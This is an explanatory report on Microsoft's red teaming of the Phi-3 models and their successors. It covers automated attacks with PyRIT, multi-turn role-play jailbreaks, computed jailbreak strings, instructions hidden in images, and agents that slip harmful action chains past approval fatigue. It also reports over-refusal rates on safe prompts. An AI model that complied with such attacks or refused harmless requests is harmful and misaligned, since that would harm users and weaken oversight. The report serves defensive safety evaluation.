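Typing thousands of such conversations by hand would be impractical, so the red team used PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, which Microsoft had released as open source earlier that year. PyRIT can send a large set of prompts to a model, rewrite them in other forms or languages, and store the replies. It can also use a second language model to play the attacker over several turns and a third to grade each reply provisionally.

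The tool greatly reduced the amount people had to read, but they still chose which harms to look for, tried out new ideas by hand and checked the results. Checking is necessary because an automatic grader is a classifier and, like the 2020 coronavirus model, can raise many false alarms when harmful items are rare. People also need to sample the replies the grader did not flag, because it may have missed harmful ones.

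### Why benchmarks were not enough

The Phi-3 team concluded that users would bring up far too many situations for a single round of fine-tuning to cover. A benchmark is a fixed list of questions about harms somebody has already thought of. It is good for comparing versions because every model gets the same test, but it doesn't let testers follow up on a suspicious answer. A red teamer who notices that the model's safeguards are weaker when it writes lyrics can spend the next hour trying more requests for lyrics.

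Some benchmarks also measure how well a model recognises harm, but a model that recognises an insult can still write one on request. ToxiGen, a set of 274,000 machine-generated prompts, tests whether a model can detect hate speech. DecodingTrust covers privacy, fairness and several other subjects, and the team warned that its scores mainly reflect how well a model understands such risks.

This is a good argument for red teaming alongside benchmarks. The case for repeated rounds is plausible but rests mostly on the team's experience. The team compared models before and after several rounds, but did not compare the cycle with one large fine-tuning job on the same amount of data. Red teaming results also depend on who does the testing and how much time they have, which makes them hard for others to reproduce.

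Independence from the trainers helps because trainers tend to test for the problems they have just worked on, and they may be under pressure to ship the model. The AI Red Team is separate from the people who build the technology, as Ray notes, so it has less reason to go easy on their work. But it is still part of Microsoft, and its independence fades somewhat as the rounds go on. Once the trainers have built data around its findings, the old attacks are no longer a fair test, and the red team needs new ones.

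### Deciding what to fix

In the last stage, the red team's findings and the benchmark results became a list of weaknesses for the next round of training. Ray describes a similar division of labour across Microsoft. The red team passes each problem to a measurement team, which assesses how serious it is, and other groups then deal with it.

How people describe the weakness affects what the trainers write. If they file the invented case under "songs", the trainers will write more songs, and the same approach may still work with a mock award speech. If they call it "gradual escalation", the trainers will write conversations of many kinds, which takes longer but should protect against more attacks. The red team can't tell from the transcripts alone which description is right, so it has to try some variations.

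Suppose the trainers choose the broader description, and in the next round the red team makes 50 new attempts and none succeeds. That would be encouraging, but a model that still failed 5 percent of the time would withstand 50 independent attempts about one time in 13. The team has to decide whether to keep testing, move on to another weakness or release the model. Microsoft reported several rounds for Phi-3 but published no score at which a model counted as safe enough, so that decision was a matter of judgement.

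## Results of the cycle and how it has held up, 2024 to 2026

After several rounds of the break-fix cycle, the Phi-3 models produced on average 75 percent less harmful content in response to a set of the AI Red Team's prompts. This is the main result of *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024), the Microsoft report that names Engler as a contributor. The improvement is large, but Microsoft left out details readers need to interpret it, and results on other tests were more mixed.

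### What the 75 percent leaves open

The figure is relative, so a model that gave harmful answers to 60 percent of the prompts before the cycle would give them to 15 percent afterwards, and one that started at 8 percent would end at 2 percent. The team warned that its raw percentages are inflated because the red team wrote the prompts to draw out harmful answers. Ordinary users should see far fewer harmful answers.

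An average can also hide a type of harm that barely improved. *PyRIT* (2024), the paper on the red team's automation tool, is somewhat reassuring because it reports that harmful content fell significantly in all 15 categories of harm the red team tested. The Phi-3 report lists 20 authors for that paper, and Engler is not among them.

A bigger problem is that the models may have been trained on the test prompts. The trainers wrote new data to address the red team's findings, and Haider and colleagues do not say whether they kept the prompts behind the 75 percent figure out of training. If those prompts were included, the result partly shows how well the models learned them in particular. The red team could have checked this by, for example, giving the trainers 800 of 1,000 prompts and testing on the other 200. Holding back whole types of attack would have been better still, since two prompts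 that use the same trick test nearly the same thing.

It is also hard to tell from this result how much repeating the cycle helped, because the comparison was with models that had no safety training, so the 75 percent reduction includes whatever the first round achieved. For example, if harmful answers fell from 60 to 25 percent in the first round and reached 15 percent after the last, the total reduction would be 75 percent, but the later rounds would account for only 10 of the 45 percentage points.

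### Refusing too much

The red team's prompts cannot reveal over-refusal, but XSTest can, because it combines 200 unsafe prompts with 250 safe ones. A safe one might ask how to kill a frozen computer program. The team published refusal rates, which convert to these counts:

| Model | Unsafe prompts refused, of 200 | Safe prompts refused, of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 150 | 58 |
| Phi-3-small | 193 | 66 |
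| Phi-3-medium | 158 | 31 |
| Llama-3 8B (Meta) | 163 | 6 |
| Gemma 7B (Google) | 191 | 54 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 2 |
| Phi-2 (Microsoft, 2023) | 3 | 1 |

Haider and colleagues describe a trade-off in which models that refuse more harmful prompts also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Phi-3-small and Phi-3-medium fit this pattern, as the small model refused 35 more unsafe prompts and 35 more safe ones than the medium model. But Llama-3 did better than Phi-3-medium on both measures, with five more correct refusals and 25 fewer mistaken ones. The team called Llama-3's results slightly better, which is fair for the unsafe prompts but not for the safe ones, where Phi-3-medium made about five times as many mistakes. The trade-off is evidently not fixed, and Microsoft had room to improve.

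As with the 2020 coronavirus classifier, how much these mistakes matter depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 suspicious-looking requests were harmful. At the XSTest rates, Phi-3-medium would refuse 790 harmful requests and 1,116 harmless ones, so most of its refusals would be wrong. Llama-3 would refuse 815 harmful requests and 216 harmless ones. Most everyday requests don't look suspicious, so over-refusal would be much rarer in general use, but it would still be a nuisance for a nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist writing about a murder.

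### Tests with a simulated attacker

Microsoft also had GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, play a hostile user over several turns and then grade the replies from 0 (no harm) to 7 (severe harm). The table gives the percentage of replies that reached a threshold severity, so lower is better. The threshold was 3 for the first two tests and 1 for the others.

| Test | Phi-3-mini | Phi-3-small | Phi-3-medium | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama-3 8B |
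|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing harmful text | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Summarizing harmful text | 10.0 | 11.0 | 11.2 | 22.3 | 10.3 | 8.2 |
| Jailbreaks | 12.3 | 10.7 | 11.1 | 15.6 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| Reproducing protected material, such as song lyrics | 24.0 | 25.3 | 25.1 | 56.2 | 38.3 | 37.3 |

The Phi-3 models did best at refusing to continue harmful text and to reproduce protected material. They did much worse when asked to summarize harmful text, where Llama-3 beat all three. This may be because summarizing is usually a legitimate task, and an accurate summary of a hateful speech contains some of the hate. The gap between 8.2 and 10.0 percent might also be due to chance, since Microsoft did not report the number of conversations.

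The use of GPT-4 as the grader is another source of doubt. The trainers had also used it to rewrite answers in their public safety data, so it was grading models trained partly on its own replies. Any harmful content that GPT-4 misclassifies as harmless could have been missed in both the rewriting and the grading.

No model won overall on DecodingTrust. Phi-3-small scored 0.589 for fairness, the lowest of the six models tested, while Gemma scored 0.950. The fairness test changes a detail such as a person's gender and checks whether the model's answer stays the same. All three Phi-3 models beat Mistral and Gemma at detecting hate speech in ToxiGen.

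### Phi-3.5 in four languages

The red team tested the original Phi-3 models only in English. In August 2024 Microsoft announced two multilingual successors, Phi-3.5-mini and the larger Phi-3.5-MoE. The red team tested Phi-3.5-MoE in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Fluent speakers ran the tests by hand, using the same prompts translated into each language.

They found the model similarly safe in all four languages. It usually refused direct requests and resisted well-known jailbreaks. It refused slightly more often in English, but this made no significant difference to the amount of harmful content. It also often refused in English when the request was in another language, which is odd for the user but safe. The result is encouraging because the safety training had been in English only, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues,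 2025).

Role-play over several turns worked in every language, including English. The testers used it to get sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech from the model. The Phi-3 red team had already tested gradual escalation in long conversations, so the newer model had a familiar kind of weakness.

Results from automated tests were less even across languages. On XSafety, a set of about 2,800 malicious prompts per language, Phi-3.5-MoE refused 88 percent in Spanish but only 66 percent in Chinese and 71 percent in Japanese. Mistral-Nemo, a rival model, had a similar gap, so the translations or the grading may be part of the cause. A reply that isn't a refusal may also be harmless, which would reconcile these scores with what the human testers saw. The red team did not test less widely used languages extensively, and Haider and colleagues warn that English safety training may carry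 over less well to them.

### Advice to developers and the question of added risk

Microsoft expected other companies to adapt the Phi-3 models and left much of the responsibility for safety with them. Haider and colleagues advise developers to add classifiers, repeat the tests, limit the length of conversations, tell people they are talking to an AI, and connect the model to reliable documents when accuracy matters. They also advise developers to check any code the model writes, and not to let the model influence decisions about credit, jobs or housing without further assessment and work to reduce bias.

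The team also recommends further fine-tuning for each use, which can weaken the safeguards. Researchers showed in 2023 that a small amount of further training could undo much of a model's safety training, and that even harmless examples could weaken it. A company that trains Phi-3 on its customer service records might therefore make it less safe without meaning to, which makes the advice to test again more important. The 75 percent result applies to the models as Microsoft released them and may not hold for adapted versions.

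The XSTest results support Microsoft's claim that releasing Phi-3 had no meaningful effect on the overall risk from AI, even though Phi-3's safeguards are fragile. Of the 200 unsafe prompts, Mistral 7B refused only 8 and Microsoft's own Phi-2 refused 3. Anyone who wanted a small model that rarely refused could already download one, so removing Phi-3's safeguards would give them little new.

A copy of Phi-3-mini without safeguards would add risk mainly through its ability. Microsoft presented the model as competitive with GPT-3.5 and with Mixtral 8x7B, a far larger open-weight model, although it could run on a phone. If that is right, an unguarded copy would be more useful to a criminal than Phi-2 and cheaper to run than Mixtral. Engler had warned of this trend in 2023. One release probably still added little risk, but every developer can make the same argument by pointing to the models already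 available, and many small additions can add up to a large risk.

In 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, found that leaving dangerous biology out of a model's original training text protected it against later retraining much better than safeguards added after that training. This approach probably would not help with the insults, scams and hate speech that made up much of the Phi-3 testing, since they require no specialist knowledge that could be left out.

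### Raising the cost of an attack

By October 2024 the AI Red Team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues drew eight lessons from them. The last is that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. They cite theoretical and experimental work showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. Safety training can make that prompt harder to find, but it can't guarantee that none exists.

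They therefore borrow cybersecurity's goal of making an attack cost more than it is worth. Suppose a successful jailbreak is worth $100 to a fraudster whose time costs $30 an hour. If the jailbreak takes one hour, the fraudster makes $70. If several break-fix rounds raise the time to four hours, the fraudster would lose $20 and has no reason to try. Engler's 2023 argument about phishing used the same economics from the attacker's side.

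Bullwinkel and colleagues cite Phi-3 as an example of break-fix cycles, which are one way to make a model harder to attack. A fix can also create new problems, so they suggest that continuous work by attackers and defenders may be more effective than a single round of red teaming. Regulation can also help by requiring better security and punishing attackers. The researchers hope that attacks on language models will follow the same course as buffer overflows, memory errors that were common in software in the early 2000s and still occur but are now largely under control.

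The argument is sound for a chatbot that runs on a company's servers, but weaker for open-weight models. Someone who has downloaded Phi-3 can easily try as many prompts as they like. One person can also remove the safeguards and share the result, so that everybody else can get an unprotected model with almost no effort. Even for hosted models, Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledged in January 2025 that jailbreaking most of them still took few resources.

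They also noticed that the larger Phi-3 models generally followed instructions better, which may make a model easier to jailbreak because a jailbreak is a set of instructions. In Microsoft's automated tests, however, the smallest Phi-3 model had the worst jailbreak score, although the three models' scores were close.

Engler is not one of the paper's 26 authors, but they thank her, among others, for valuable feedback. That acknowledgment gives no reason to credit her with the paper's ideas. Thirteen of the 17 people whom the Phi-3 report lists under the AI Red Team co-wrote this later paper.

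### Later Phi models

Microsoft kept the cycle for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model described in *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024). The AI Red Team spent two weeks testing it, posing as both average and hostile users. They found that it behaved much like the Phi-3 family, and the trainers dealt with several risky behaviours in further rounds of safety post-training. This time the red team also used Phi-3-medium's parameters to calculate strings of text that broke that model's safeguards. The strings did not work on Phi-4. This is encouraging, but a stronger test would be to calculate new strings from Phi-4 itself, which anyone who downloads the model can do.

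Phi-4 did better than the Phi-3 models on some automated tests and worse on others. Its jailbreak rate was 7.3 percent, lower than that of any Phi-3 model, and it reproduced protected material about half as often. But it continued harmful text in 3.6 percent of cases, the highest rate of any model in the comparison, while the Phi-3 models did so in at most 1 percent. GPT-4o graded Phi-4, while the Phi-3 figures appear to be ones Microsoft had already published using the older GPT-4, so some of the difference may come from the grading. Still, a new model does not automatically keep the gains of the old one, so its trainers have to check for old weaknesses again.

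Microsoft also applied the method to Phi-4-mini. The model card, reproduced in NVIDIA's *microsoft phi 4 mini instruct*, refers to the Phi-3 report for the safety training method and describes improvements in refusals and resistance to jailbreaks in several languages. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) states that the company reviewed and red teamed every Phi model before release.

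Image inputs give attackers another way to get harmful responses from a model. Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, released in March 2026, failed 1.4 percent of automated safety tests with text alone and 4.5 percent of those with images, according to *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026). The AI Red Team had seen the same weakness in another model, which usually refused written requests for illegal content but often complied when the instructions were in a picture. The safety section for the 2026 model describes training on public and internal data followed by automated red teaming, but does not mention the AI Red Team or repeated rounds. Microsoft may have used both, but it documented the process less fully than it had for Phi-3 and Phi-4.

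Microsoft is replacing Phi with a newer model in its own products. Al-Joundi (2026) set out in *Microsoft Aion Instruct* a plan to replace Phi Silica, the 3.8-billion-parameter model built into Windows, with the 2.3-billion-parameter Aion Instruct. Faisal (2026) reports in *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model* that Aion has also replaced Phi-4-mini in the Edge browser and that anyone can download it. Microsoft announced the Windows plan ahead of a technical report, so it did not say whether Aion went through a break-fix cycle. This matters because Phi-3.5 failed in long conversations, and Aion allows much longer ones by accepting about nine times as much text as Phi Silica.

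Microsoft also added an invisible watermark to Aion's text to meet legal requirements in some regions. Engler's 2023 doubts about watermarks still apply, but developers, at least at large companies, can now have a legal reason to add them.

### Testing agents in 2026

The red team's work has since grown, with more than 100 operations in 2025, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). It has also changed, because much of the new risk comes from AI agents, which may combine several models with outside data and software. Testing one model at a time therefore misses problems in how the parts work together.

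Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) describes what the red team found in a year of testing agents. The weakness the team exploited most consistently was human approval, the step at which a person is supposed to catch mistakes. People who see too many requests start to approve them without thinking. An agent can also reach a harmful result through steps that each look routine. In an invented example, a user lets an agent open a folder, compress some files and send an attachment. The harm is visible only in the full sequence, which emails the company's payroll to a stranger. In some tests, the attack needed no human involvement after the user had started the agent.

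Another round of safety training might make the model in this example more suspicious, but it would not change which folders the agent can open or whom it can email. The red team therefore recommends testing the whole system on complete tasks and making changes outside the model. These include stricter approval for actions that are hard to reverse, and approval requests based on what the agent is about to do rather than on its own description. As with Phi-3, the red team looks for weaknesses and other teams fix them, but many of the fixes are now in permissions and software. Microsoft describes a wider move from checks at release to continuous monitoring.
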